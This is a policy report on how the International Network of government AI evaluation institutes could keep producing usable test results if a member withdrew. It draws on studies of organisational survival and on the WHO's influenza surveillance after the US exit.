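# Designing international AI evaluation cooperation that survives one member's withdrawal

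## What AI evaluation networks share, and the ways a member can withdraw

Since 2023 governments have been setting up public bodies to test advanced AI models, and in November 2024 nine countries and the European Union began doing part of that work together. They run joint tests, share software and test questions, and agree on methods. The cooperation is voluntary, and a few members build most of the testing tools and run most of the tests. Designers of such an arrangement have to ask whether it would still produce usable results if one of those few left, stopped paying, stopped communicating or blocked access to something the others need.

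### Evaluations and the institutes that run them

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines AI evaluation as the assessment of AI models and systems to establish their safety properties, capabilities and risks. These empirical tests include red-teaming, in which evaluators attack a model to make it misbehave, and benchmarks, which score a model's answers to a fixed set of questions.

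*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which several governments tested AI agents, which are models that can call tools and act as well as answer questions. The testers gave each agent a task, such as finding a fake passport, and a set of tools that only simulated actions. Software recorded every step. An agent passed if it refused outright and failed if it carried out any part of the harmful task. Two other language models judged each record, and human reviewers then made their own judgement with access to the models' verdicts. The pass rate is the share of all tasks that the humans marked as passes. The discrepancy rate is the share of tasks on which the human and the judging model disagreed, excluding those that the human could not classify.

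The second number explains much of why governments do this together. Adan and colleagues put it at 15% to 41% in that exercise, depending on the judging model, and it was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most risk categories. An automated score in those languages is of little use until someone who reads the language has checked it.

In this report, "institute" means any government body that tests AI models, whatever its official name. The UK set up the first in November 2023, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation. It has been called the AI Security Institute (AISI) since February 2025. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, notes that Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Leading developers have voluntarily given it pre-release access, meaning permission to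 test a model before customers can use it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that the institute cannot compel a company to disclose anything, require changes to a model or stop a release. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) replaced the US AI Safety Institute in 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and writes guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems.

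Language is one reason to pool the work. Another is that the same model reaches every country at about the same time. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a diplomatic statement, argues that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, because frontier models cross borders in their development, deployment and impact. Pooling also means ten institutes don't each have to build the same test, and it makes their results easier to compare. The first joint test showed that small differences in method can change a result, according to NIST's *FACT SHEET* on the founding of the network. When two institutes report different scores for one model, they need some way to tell whether the model behaved differently or was tested differently.

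### The International Network

These governments cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the International Network). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States as chair. The members date the network from that meeting, but Rost dates it from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where governments declared their intention to cooperate.

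The network kept the same members but took its new name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where the UK also became coordinator. The British government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement.

This cooperation is not based on a treaty. The mission statement that all ten members adopted, as NIST quotes it, describes the Network as "intended to be a forum" and uses similarly non-binding phrases for what members will do, such as "aim to facilitate" and "intend to encourage". The members left governance, structure and meeting frequency for later discussion. A member can therefore stop contributing without breaching any obligation, and the others have no notice period in which to prepare.

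### What the members share

Adan and colleagues use "evaluation infrastructure" to mean everything a test depends on, from computing power to the agreements that keep it available. Between them, the members have shared or promised to share at least seven of these things.

- **Models to test.** The first joint exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. This is an open-weight model: anyone with enough computing power can download its trained parameters and run it.
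- **Software.** The UK institute has released Inspect, its platform for running evaluations, as open source, so institutes elsewhere can use it without asking.
- **Test questions.** For the agent tests of 2025 Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, together with the imitation tools they needed.
- **Computing.** In an earlier exercise Singapore ran two models in ten languages on its own platform. Kenyan staff could then analyse the Kiswahili answers without running a model themselves.
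- **Staff.** The British and American institutes agreed to explore exchanges of personnel, in a memorandum that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) quotes. It was a promise between two members rather than a scheme of the whole Network.
- **Money.** At the founding meeting governments and philanthropies announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images used for fraud. South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years.
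- **Methods.** In July 2026 the members completed their first joint guidance for outside evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its subjects, among them how to choose benchmarks, how to keep results comparable and what to log.

When a member withdraws, the others keep some of these contributions and lose the rest. If Britain left tomorrow, every other member would still have Inspect as it stood that day. The remaining members would also keep the Kenyan fraud tasks and the joint guidance if Kenya or the United States left. These resources would gradually become outdated because nobody would be obliged to maintain them. Computing, staff time and money stop when the supplier stops providing them. So does access to unreleased models, but that access depends on the companies that own the models, which are not members.

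The $11 million never formed a common fund. Australia was to spend its share through its national science agency, and South Korea through its own institute's programme. The American contribution of $3.8 million came from USAID, the foreign aid agency, and covered a single fiscal year.

### Four forms of withdrawal

For design purposes, a member withdraws whenever it takes away something it supplied. Withdrawal takes four forms.

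In a *formal exit*, the kind of withdrawal that legal clauses cover, a member gives notice and its membership ends. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows this on 90 days' notice, and North Korea left it in 2003. The International Network has no comparable procedure.

In *defunding*, a member stays in the network but stops providing money. This can happen without anyone deciding to cut funding, because a pledge for one fiscal year, like USAID's, lapses unless somebody renews it. A four-year pledge, like South Korea's, at least gives the other members time to look for a replacement.

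A member can also withdraw by going *silent*. It stays on the list but stops sending people, data or results, usually without announcing it, so the others may take months to work out whether it is delayed or has left. Silence is probably the easiest way to withdraw from a voluntary network and the hardest to write a rule against.

*Blocked access* occurs when a government prevents the other members from reaching something within its jurisdiction. Stan reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relays a Telegraph story that the White House had dropped the request by 11 October. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The British institute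 could therefore lose access without any action by CAISI, the American body in the Network.

The American record shows that these forms of withdrawal can occur separately. The United States co-led the first joint exercise, gave only input to the second, and was absent from the third, in July 2025. Seah and colleagues name the nine participants in the third exercise, and the United States is not among them. Rost goes further and writes that the United States "withdrew from joint testing commitments", leaving the Network's coordinating function "increasingly nominal".

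The record shows only that the United States was absent from one exercise, which is not enough to support that claim. Five months later CAISI hosted the other members in San Diego. In February 2026 the Network published a list of testing practices on which its members agreed, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits much of it to CAISI's efforts. According to the same notice, the United States takes part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and these aims give it reasons to stay. In July 2026 AISI still listed the United States among the ten members, and the guidance the members finished that month builds on a NIST document. It is also unclear which commitments Rost means. The founding documents make best practice in testing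 a priority, but nothing in the text NIST published requires a member to join a particular exercise.

It is unclear why the United States did not take part in the exercise, which dates from July 2025. The Secretary of Commerce had given CAISI new instructions a month earlier, and the agency may have missed the joint test because it was reorganising or because it had a policy against joint tests. A fourth exercise would have helped to show which, but Adan and colleagues, who looked for every exercise published up to October 2026, found only three.

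The United States fell silent in joint testing but kept working on methods, and for some weeks in 2026 it blocked a partner's access to unreleased models. It did all this without formally leaving, so a clause triggered by "withdrawal from the Network" would not have applied.

### What it means to survive

A network should count as surviving a member's withdrawal only if it continues to deliver usable output in time for the people who need it. It could keep its name, website and yearly meeting and still produce nothing anyone can use.

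Quality here depends largely on whether results are comparable. A score is usable if another institute can see how the testers obtained it and get roughly the same one. Timeliness depends on the decision the result is meant to inform. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects, some of them technically strong, and found none with documented access to a model before its release. The projects' evidence arrived after the developers had decided. A government that wants to influence a release gets little use from a careful result that comes three months late.

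The standard applies to each function separately, because a network may meet it in one and fail it in another. The International Network ran its third joint exercise without the United States, in nine languages and with a separate strand on cybersecurity, which is evidence that joint testing could continue without a founding leader. Yet no further exercise had appeared fifteen months later. The American absence cannot explain the lack of further exercises by itself, because nine members had just run one without American help. The Network's turn towards guidance documents may have as much to do with it. The Network has continued to produce work on methods, with the agreed practices of February 2026 and the guidance of July.

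The joint exercises develop testing methods and should not be expected to deliver safety verdicts on new models. Seah and colleagues state that they wanted to learn how to test agents properly and that test results were not their main concern. They do not name the models they tested. Warnings about an unreleased model come from access that a single institute negotiates with the developer. That access could disappear even if the Network continued all its joint activities.

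The Network's history is too short to show which designs survive a member's withdrawal, so the better evidence comes from three older systems. The first is the World Health Organization's influenza surveillance, in which many countries send virus samples to a few collaborating centres, national laboratories that the organisation designates to analyse samples for everyone. The United States hosts one of these centres but has left the organisation. The second is the International Monitoring System, which detects nuclear explosions with seismic and other sensors. It has more than 330 facilities, and the organisation that built it has 187 member states, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). The third is nuclear safeguards, the inspections, measurements and records that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material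 to weapons.

All three do technical work with things their members own, as the AI institutes do, and all three have lost the money, data or cooperation of an important member. Unlike the Network, each has a treaty or a permanent organisation behind it. Rost raises a deeper difficulty with the comparison to safeguards, which is that inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, whereas an AI evaluation can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. The older systems are therefore of little use for deciding how to test a model, but they are useful for deciding who should hold the samples, stations and records, and who can take over when the usual supplier is gone.

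## Finding out what the network would lose with each member

Members of a network can work out in advance which of their joint functions would stop if one of them left, but they need a table of what each member can do. Research on older international organisations gives a rough idea of how often states leave and how often the organisation then ceases to exist, but it doesn't help predict which functions would fail.

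### How often states leave, and whether they return

In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) use mainly news archives to count 387 withdrawals across 534 organisations between 1914 and 2022. That is three or four a year, and the rate has not risen recently. Threats to leave are much more common, but about 90% of them are not carried out, because governments often use them to bargain. In 2018 the United States said it would leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower postal costs and dropped the plan before the waiting period ended. For regional organisations alone, Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi count more than 120 threats and more than 50 exits since 1945. That ratio of exits to threats is far higher than one in ten, but it does not reliably measure how often governments carry out their threats, because a state can leave without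 threatening to.

The states that leave tend to want different policies from the other members and to be losing power relative to them. They usually leave alone, but a powerful state's exit makes other exits more likely. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) in 2012, and by 2017 eight more states had left, including France and Belgium. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas caution that states leaving together may simply share a complaint. Either way, a network should check what it would lose if two or three members left at once.

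About half of the states that leave international organizations later return, according to the 2026 brief. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, an earlier study by the same two political scientists (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024), puts the share at 40%. The United States returned to the International Labour Organization five years after announcing its exit, to Interpol after eight and to UNESCO after twenty. Even the shortest of these gaps is longer than the International Network has existed. Keeping a seat open for a departed member is easy and probably wise, but the others still have to replace its work in the meantime.

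### Whether the organisation survives

The 2024 study covers 532 formal organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died. An organisation counts as dead when it falls below three member states, holds no full meeting for ten years or dissolves its secretariat. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas used a survival model to estimate how a withdrawal changes an organisation's yearly risk of death, and found no clear effect on average. Only 13% of withdrawals were followed by the organisation's death at any later date, and only 7% of deaths came after a withdrawal.

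Who leaves matters more. The exit of a founding member has a coefficient of 1.66 in their model, which means an organisation that had just lost a founder was about 5.3 times (*e*^1.66) as likely to die in the following year as a similar one that had not. The estimate is imprecise, as its standard error of 0.67 is compatible with anything from about 1.4 to 20 times.

The result is the opposite for economically powerful members, whose coefficient of −37 puts the estimated risk at effectively zero. A coefficient that extreme normally means the event never happened in the data, so it seems that no organisation in the model died in the year right after a powerful state announced its exit, though some died later. Of the 51 organisations that lost a powerful member, 44 survived and five died. The other two presumably merged or had successors, which the study does not count as deaths. The United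 States left twelve organisations between 1919 and 2011, and all of them survived.

Whether an organization survives a member's departure can depend on whether the others can replace what that member contributed. They can replace money if they are willing to pay. When the United States left UNIDO in 1996, UNIDO lost a quarter of its budget. It cut staff and restructured, Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland pledged extra money. The members of a bauxite cartel, however, cannot replace a large producer's bauxite. Australia, which produced 30% of the world's bauxite, announced in 1991 that it would leave the International Bauxite Association, and by 1997 the association no longer existed.

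*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) uses a wider definition of death that includes mergers and replacement by a successor. Of 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39%) had died by 2015. These lasted 23 years on average, and 22% of them died within ten years of founding. The yearly risk of death was about 40% lower for technical and scientific bodies than for economic organisations, and those that did end were more likely than other kinds to pass their work to a successor. Organisations with more members were also more likely to survive, though this may be partly because successful organisations attract members.

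Staff seem to matter too. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, studied 150 organisations and found that those with more than 50 permanent staff had between a tenth and a quarter of the yearly risk of death of smaller ones, depending on the model. Only four of the large ones died. Secretariat staff can broker compromises, find new donors and lobby for their organisation's survival. But the staff numbers come from the last year available, and exact numbers were missing for a third of the sample, mostly organisations that had failed. Debre and Dijkstra coded a body as small when they found no sign of a sizeable staff, so a dying organisation could look small because it was dying. They checked older yearbooks and found that few organisations changed category, which partly answers this worry.

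Debre and Dijkstra also tested whether flexible treaties help organisations survive, and found no effect from withdrawal clauses, amendment procedures or loosely worded mandates. A good exit clause may still be worth having for other reasons.

All these studies treat organisations as either dead or alive. The political scientist Julia Gray objects to that and adds a class of "zombies" that persist in name but do very little. In Gray's count of international economic organisations, only about half were functioning. Gray's later essay, *Life, Death, Inertia, Change* (2020), treats inertia as one of several ways in which organisations respond to a crisis. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni takes the example of the Arab Maghreb Union from Gray's work. The union stopped meeting in 1994, when Libya refused to take its turn as president, and started again in 2012. In a later article, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni describes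 how the river commissions for the Elbe, the Oder and the Danube never met again after Germany withdrew from the conventions behind them in 1936, though nobody formally dissolved them.

### What these averages cannot show about the International Network

The datasets cover treaty-based organisations with secretariats or headquarters, and none includes anything like the International Network. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni left out informal institutions partly because it is hard to say exactly when one has ended. A wave of exits from informal bodies would therefore hardly show up in the data. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave 66 international bodies, about half of them part of the UN system. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that only a handful are formal intergovernmental organisations, and that most of the non-UN ones are forums, coalitions, funds and programmes.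 Informal bodies may well be easier to leave, but we can't tell how much easier from the historical rate of three or four exits a year.

The finding about founders does not help much either. The Network has had the same ten members since it began, so every exit would be a founder's exit. The United States is both a founder and the richest member, and the two estimates point in opposite directions for that combination. It is also unclear whether founders' exits cause organizations to die. Two founders of the International Tin Council, the United States and Brazil, declined to sign its new agreement in 1982, and the council died in 1990. By then new technology and overproduction by outsiders had made it nearly impossible for the council to hold up the tin price, so the exits may have been a symptom of its decline.

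The result on staff size gives little reason to think the Network will last, because its mission statement set up no secretariat. Debre and Dijkstra say their findings raise questions about how durable networked and informal designs are. But they didn't test any such designs, and a network that needs few central staff may not have much that can collapse.

The most serious gap is that survival is the wrong thing to measure. A network that met in December 2025 and then did nothing would count as alive until December 2035, though its users would have noticed long before then that it had stopped working. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas leave the effect of withdrawals on an organisation's output to future research. Until somebody does that research, the members of a network have to examine its output function by function.

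### How to build a dependency table

A dependency table sets the network's functions against the members able to perform each one. Drawing one up takes five steps.

1. **List the functions.** Write each one as an output that somebody would miss. "Testing" is too broad, because some member will always be doing some testing. "Running cybersecurity tests on an AI agent" is about right.
2. **List who can perform each function today.** A member counts only if it has done the job with its own staff, computing and access to models. Write down when it last did so, and let the entry lapse after a fixed time. Eighteen months seems reasonable in a field where the models and the tests both change every few months.
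3. **Remove one member.** Cross it out of every row. Then cross out any other member that can do the job only because of something the removed member supplies or is able to block. Put everyone back and repeat with the next member.
4. **Mark the rows with no holder left, or only one.** With no holder the function stops. With one, it stops at the next exit. Rost counts resistance to such single points of failure among the basic requirements of a resilient institution.
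5. **Estimate the replacement time.** Ask how long another member would need to take over, and compare that with how long the users can wait.

The last comparison determines which gaps are urgent. A joint exercise on methods can be delayed six months with little loss, but a six-month gap in pre-release testing means missing every release during that time.

Removing members one at a time misses group exits, like those from UNIDO. After the single removals, it is worth repeating the third and fourth steps for any pair of members that are likely to leave together or that rely on the same supplier.

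The second step takes most of the work because institutes seldom publish what they can do. They do publish which exercises they joined, but that is much weaker evidence of their abilities.

### Why taking part overstates capacity

Adan and colleagues provide the best available evidence on this. They used the reports on the three joint exercises to write one record for each institute in each exercise. This produced 29 records, ten from the pilot of November 2024, ten from the exercise of February 2025 and nine from that of July 2025. They recorded whether the institute designed any tests, whether it ran models, whether it had direct access to the models or worked on someone else's results, and how strong the evidence is. Three researchers coded the material and settled disagreements by discussion.

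The study separates two kinds of authority. *Design authority* means deciding which harms count, which tasks and measures to use, and how to score the answers. Its strong form is setting these rules, and its weaker form is contributing tasks or languages under rules that someone else has set. *Infrastructure authority* means controlling the computing, data, funding and model access on which a test runs. Adan and colleagues devised this distinction to find out who can evaluate AI independently. It also suits the study of withdrawal, because a departing host takes its infrastructure with it. The people who helped design a test would still know how it works, but they may have nothing to run it on.

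Only 13 of the 29 records show an institute running a model. Three of the ten participating institutes did so in the pilot, four of ten in February 2025 and six of nine in July 2025. Counting every participant as a tester would therefore overstate how many institutes ran models. The institutes that led an exercise, or one of its strands, always ran models and also built the tools for analysing the results.

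A member can have much more of one kind of authority than the other, as Kenya did. In February 2025 its staff checked the answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis of them. By July they were also contributing the fraud tasks already mentioned and helping to analyse the cybersecurity records. Yet Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments. Of the four institutes outside the leadership that contributed substantially to the July design, only Kenya's did not run models. Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to rerun the tests or reuse the material. If Singapore withdrew, Kenya would still have ten well-made tasks and people who understand them, but there is no public evidence that it would have a machine to run them on.

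Canada is in much the same position despite its wealth. Its staff translated and checked Cantonese and Farsi, wrote the analyses for those languages and contributed to the cybersecurity work, but no report records Canada running a model in any exercise. Adan and colleagues conclude that the divide comes from how joint testing assigns work, not from national income.

They coded their twelve African projects in the same way. Teams that designed their own test but depended on others for computing or model access reached partial independence at most. Only Sunbird AI in Uganda and the South African group behind SAfriSenti, a collection of tweets, reached the highest level, and both controlled their own resources. The authors concede that this pattern is partly a matter of definition, since they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence.

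The study rests on published reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so members marked "none recorded" may have done work that the reports leave out. The report on the pilot names only its three leaders, so the roles of the other seven members are unknown. The documents also don't show whether Canada was unable to run models or had agreed to leave that to others. The coding covers only what institutes did in three exercises, and they may be able to do more. The United States, for example, ran models in only one of the three, but its government tests new models by itself. A dependency table based on this record is therefore a first draft, which each institute should correct with its own evidence.

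### The table for the joint exercises

Across all three exercises the totals look like this.

| Institute | Exercises with a recorded role | Led | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| European Union | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
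| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

At first glance, these totals are reassuring, because any single exit would leave at least three of the four members that have led an exercise and seven of the eight that have run models.

The results change once the functions are narrower and the old entries have lapsed. The next table counts the members that could still perform each function after one particular member had withdrawn. It uses only the July 2025 exercise, the last one within an eighteen-month limit, except in the final row, which comes from press reports on pre-release access.

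| Function | Members able to do it | Without Britain | Without Singapore | Without the US | Without Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead a cybersecurity strand | Britain | **0** | **1** | **1** | **1** |
| Lead a strand on fraud and data leaks | Singapore | **1** | **0** | **1** | **1** |
| Run tests on AI agents | Australia, Britain, EU, France, Singapore, South Korea | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Add new tasks to the leaders' own | France, Kenya | 2 | 2 | 2 | **1** |
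| Check results in Kiswahili | Kenya | **1** | **1** | **1** | **0** |
| Check results in Farsi | Canada | **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** |
| Test closed models before release | Britain, United States | **1** | 2 | **0 or 1** | 2 |

Running tests is now the network function least at risk from a member's withdrawal. Leadership is much more vulnerable, because Britain and Singapore each led a different strand alone. Kenya has no recorded model runs, but it is as hard to replace in its own row as Britain is in the cybersecurity row.

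The last row shows why the third step has to include what a member can block. The leading closed models, whose developers don't release the parameters, come mostly from American companies. Britain's early access depends on those companies, and the reported White House request of September 2026 suggests that Washington can interrupt it. If the American government withdrew from the Network but left the companies alone, Britain would be the only remaining member with early access. If it also told the companies to stop sharing, no member would have it. The Network therefore relies mainly on Britain and Singapore to lead its tests and on the United States for the most important models to test, and replacing a test leader would not make up for losing access to models, or the reverse.

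But the institutes can keep running open-weight models, whatever the makers' governments decide. The pilot used one from Meta, and the multilingual tests of February 2025 used Google's Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Large, from a French company. This is partly why an American absence need not stop the joint exercises, though it could stop an early warning about an unreleased model.

Replacement times are harder to fill in. France, South Korea and the European Union have no recorded model runs in February 2025, but all three ran their own tests that July, so they seem to have started within about five months while working alongside experienced leaders. A newcomer without those leaders would probably need longer. Nobody has yet taken over a strand from a leader who left. Australia and the EU both ran cybersecurity tests in July 2025 and look like the natural successors to Britain on that strand, while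 Japan, which co-led the multilingual tests, might succeed Singapore. How long they would need is a guess until one of them has led a small exercise as a rehearsal.

Kiswahili speakers would be easier to find than a new leader, perhaps within weeks, but hired translators would lack Kenyan officials' knowledge of local fraud. There is no sound way to estimate how long regaining pre-release access would take, because companies and the American government decide who gets it, and extra effort by the remaining institutes may not change their decision. That cell should therefore read "unknown", which should worry the members more than a long but definite delay.

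Capacity can also shrink. Japan ran its own tests in February 2025 but has no recorded model runs in July. Under the eighteen-month rule, every entry from the July exercise will lapse in January 2027 unless the members run another exercise or supply newer evidence from their national work. Members should therefore redo the table after each exercise, and at least once a year even if no exercise takes place.

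### Signs of a bad table

The most obvious error is to list a member as able to run a model when it has never run one. This usually happens when the compiler copies the list of participants or relies on each institute's description of itself. Institutes have reason to overstate what they can do, since none wants a blank entry. A date, the model's name and a link to the output settle most cases. Without such evidence, the entry should read "not shown" rather than "able" or "unable", because the member's ability is unknown.

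Capacity that a member borrows from another is harder to spot. An institute that analyses results produced on Singapore's platform cannot continue that work without Singapore, so a table that lists it as running tests will show a backup that doesn't exist. The table will also be misleading if two members depend on one supplier. Britain and the United States are both listed under pre-release testing, but both depend on the same few companies for it.

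If every row in the table has several holders, the rows are probably too broad. "Leading an exercise" had four holders in the totals above, but splitting it by subject and dropping old entries left one holder for each subject. If every benchmark gets its own row, though, nearly every row will have a single holder and the marks will no longer show where to act. An output merits its own row if someone outside the network would notice if it stopped.

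It is also a bad sign if only the large members ever appear as a risk. Compilers tend to start by asking what happens if the Americans or the British leave, and some never test the removal of Kenya or Canada. Those tests take a few minutes each, and in this case they show that the network would lose the ability to check its own automated scores in two languages.

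## How influenza surveillance kept samples and data moving after the US left the WHO

In January 2025 the United States announced that it would leave the World Health Organization (WHO). The WHO's influenza system relied on American money and still relies on American laboratories. Since the announcement, the WHO has held four meetings to choose the viruses for the next season's vaccines, and each one produced a recommendation on time. But for much of 2025, fewer virus samples travelled between countries. The loss of money affected shipping most. Analysing samples is far more demanding, but several countries could do it.

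### From a patient to a vaccine

The Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System dates from 1952. Most of its laboratories are National Influenza Centres, which test samples from patients in more than 130 countries. *Global Influenza Virus Surveillance and Characterization* (Kondor, 2026) puts the volume at 50,000 to 150,000 samples a week, year-round. The national laboratories identify which samples contain influenza, and which type. They report the counts to FluNet, the WHO's shared database, and ship some of the viruses to a collaborating centre for closer study. The WHO pays for many of these shipments.

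The collaborating centres do work that many national laboratories cannot afford, such as animal studies and research under high biological containment. Their main task is to check whether the current vaccine still matches circulating viruses. *Report on influenza viruses received and tested* (Varsani, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Melbourne centre does this. Staff grow the new virus in cells, then combine it with red blood cells, which it normally clumps together, and serum from a ferret infected with the vaccine virus. If the ferret's antibodies recognise the new virus, they stop the clumping. Staff dilute the serum step by step, and the last dilution that still prevents clumping gives a score called a titre. They count the new virus as similar to the vaccine virus if its titre is at least a quarter of the vaccine virus's.

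The centres also sequence the viruses' genes and test the viruses against serum from vaccinated people. Finally, they try to grow promising viruses in hens' eggs or approved cells to give manufacturers a starting virus, but this often fails. In 2025 the Melbourne centre tried to grow 36 H3N2 viruses in eggs and succeeded with 17. Only one of the 17 belonged to subclade K, the variant that spread around the world that autumn.

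The WHO brings the centres' experts together twice a year to compare results and recommend viruses for the next season's vaccine, in February for the northern hemisphere and in September for the southern. Kondor explains that these dates leave six to eight months to make, approve and distribute the vaccine. National regulators make the final choice, but a recommendation that came two months late would lose most of its value.

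The WHO's *Science, surveillance and solidarity* (2026) lists seven collaborating centres in six countries. They are in Melbourne, Beijing, Tokyo, London, Koltsovo in Russia, and the American cities of Atlanta and Memphis. The Atlanta centre belongs to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). That count slightly overstates the spare capacity for seasonal influenza. Varsani and colleagues count only five centres, leaving out Koltsovo and Memphis, and the WHO directs requests for reference viruses to the same five.

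### The year between the order and the exit

President Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The worst damage to the influenza system occurred during the twelve months in between, while the United States was still a member.

Communication between CDC and the WHO broke down first. CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, reported before the February 2025 meeting that the WHO had heard nothing from CDC since 24 January. CDC had also stopped sending data through FluNet. But the US government still notified the WHO of human infections with unusual influenza viruses, including one in Iowa, under the International Health Regulations, which oblige countries to report certain outbreaks. Its agriculture department also kept posting findings on H5N1 bird flu in animals.

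Maria Van Kerkhove, the WHO's director for epidemics and pandemics, said that the meeting would go ahead whether or not Americans came. She did not expect a blind spot, because the experts review six months of laboratory reports, and those would include many earlier American viruses. WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2025) appeared on 28 February, the planned date. Six months of stored results can make up for a few weeks of silence from CDC, but if the silence had continued, the results reviewed in September would have included almost nothing from the agency. The system was never tested in that way, because both CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses American vaccines, took part in that September's meeting in Sapporo, according to the transcript of FDA's *190th Meeting of the Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee* (2025).

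The shortage of money lasted longer. The United States had been the WHO's biggest funder, and the fund for shipping samples shrank after it pulled out. NPR's *Why next year's flu shot might not be as good* (2025) gives figures from Demetre Daskalakis, who ran CDC's centre for immunisation and respiratory diseases until August 2025. From February through July, CDC received 427 samples from 12 other countries. That was 60% fewer samples and 65% fewer countries than in the same months of 2024, which implies about 1,070 samples from some 34 countries in the earlier period. CDC usually receives about a dozen viruses ready for vaccine development from the WHO network, but only two had arrived by the end of August.

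These figures come only from Daskalakis, who had resigned from CDC, and the agency did not comment on them. Rebecca Kondor, who was still running the Atlanta centre, gave a milder but consistent account to the FDA's advisers in October 2025. She said that the number of foreign specimens had changed since February and that CDC was working with its colleagues to improve it. She also said that centres across the network had still tested a robust number of viruses.

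The reason Atlanta received so many fewer samples is less clear. National laboratories may have lacked the money to ship them, or may not have wanted to send them to a country that was leaving the WHO. Van Kerkhove told NPR that shipments to the whole network were down, which suggests a shortage of money. Daskalakis worried that distrust of the United States would make CDC's own losses harder to reverse. If money alone were the cause, shipments to the other centres should have fallen about as much, but the WHO declined to say how far they fell.

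### The recovery

Shipments had recovered by February 2026, according to the WHO. NPR's *Despite U.S. pull out from WHO, reps were (virtually) at the table* (2026) quotes Wenqing Zhang, the WHO's head of global respiratory threats, as saying that the "sudden gap of the financial situation" had reduced shipments in 2025. National laboratories and collaborating centres then worked to strengthen the system, and they shared more viruses. Van Kerkhove said that many high-income countries paid to send their own samples, so the WHO could give priority to shipments from poorer ones.

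This required governments that were able and willing to pay for couriers, but no new treaty or donor. It still took about a year. When NPR reported on the problem in November 2025, shipments were down and the WHO was looking for other funding.

The WHO gave no figures for the recovery, and some of it may reflect more influenza. The WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026) notes that laboratories detected more influenza between September 2025 and January 2026 than a year earlier. The peak also came in December instead of February, so laboratories had more viruses to send before the meeting. The change in who paid for shipping probably helped, but nobody outside the WHO can tell how much.

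The Melbourne centre publishes how many samples it receives. It received 13,817 in 2025, 13% more than the 12,180 it received in 2024. Australia's influenza season could account for the whole increase. About 85% of the 2025 samples were Australian, and Australia had a record number of laboratory-confirmed cases that year, 38% more than in 2024. The other 21 countries together sent 2,020 samples. The report by Varsani and colleagues therefore doesn't support the conclusion that the extra samples would once have gone to Atlanta.

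The centre's total intake is a poor measure of rerouting. It was higher in 2023, at 15,014 samples, even though Australia then had little more than half as many confirmed cases as in 2025. A better test would leave out the Australian samples and compare what each foreign country sent in 2024 and 2025, especially countries that used to send viruses to Atlanta.

### What the other centres could cover

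The previous section's method of crossing out one member at a time also works for influenza. Kondor's slides for the FDA's advisers in March 2026 show how many viruses each of the five main centres tested for the February meeting. A "poor match" here means a titre at most one-eighth of the vaccine virus's own.

| Centre | H3N2 viruses tested | Poor match with the 2025–26 vaccine virus | H1N1 viruses tested |
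|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 2,177 | 57% | 56 |
| Melbourne | 1,453 | 91% | 76 |
| Tokyo | 293 | 89% | 42 |
| London | 262 | 82% | 211 |
| Atlanta | 221 | 91% | 145 |
| All five | 4,406 | 73% | 530 |

The H3N2 tests would have shown that this part of the vaccine needed replacing even if any one centre's results had been missing. Atlanta did only 5% of the tests, and removing its results would change the overall share of viruses that were a poor match by one percentage point. Removing Beijing's results would raise that share to 90%, and removing Melbourne's would lower it to 65%.

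The slides have no comparable figures for earlier years, so they don't show whether 5% is unusually low for Atlanta. Atlanta did 27% of the H1N1 tests, so losing it would have mattered more for H1N1 testing.

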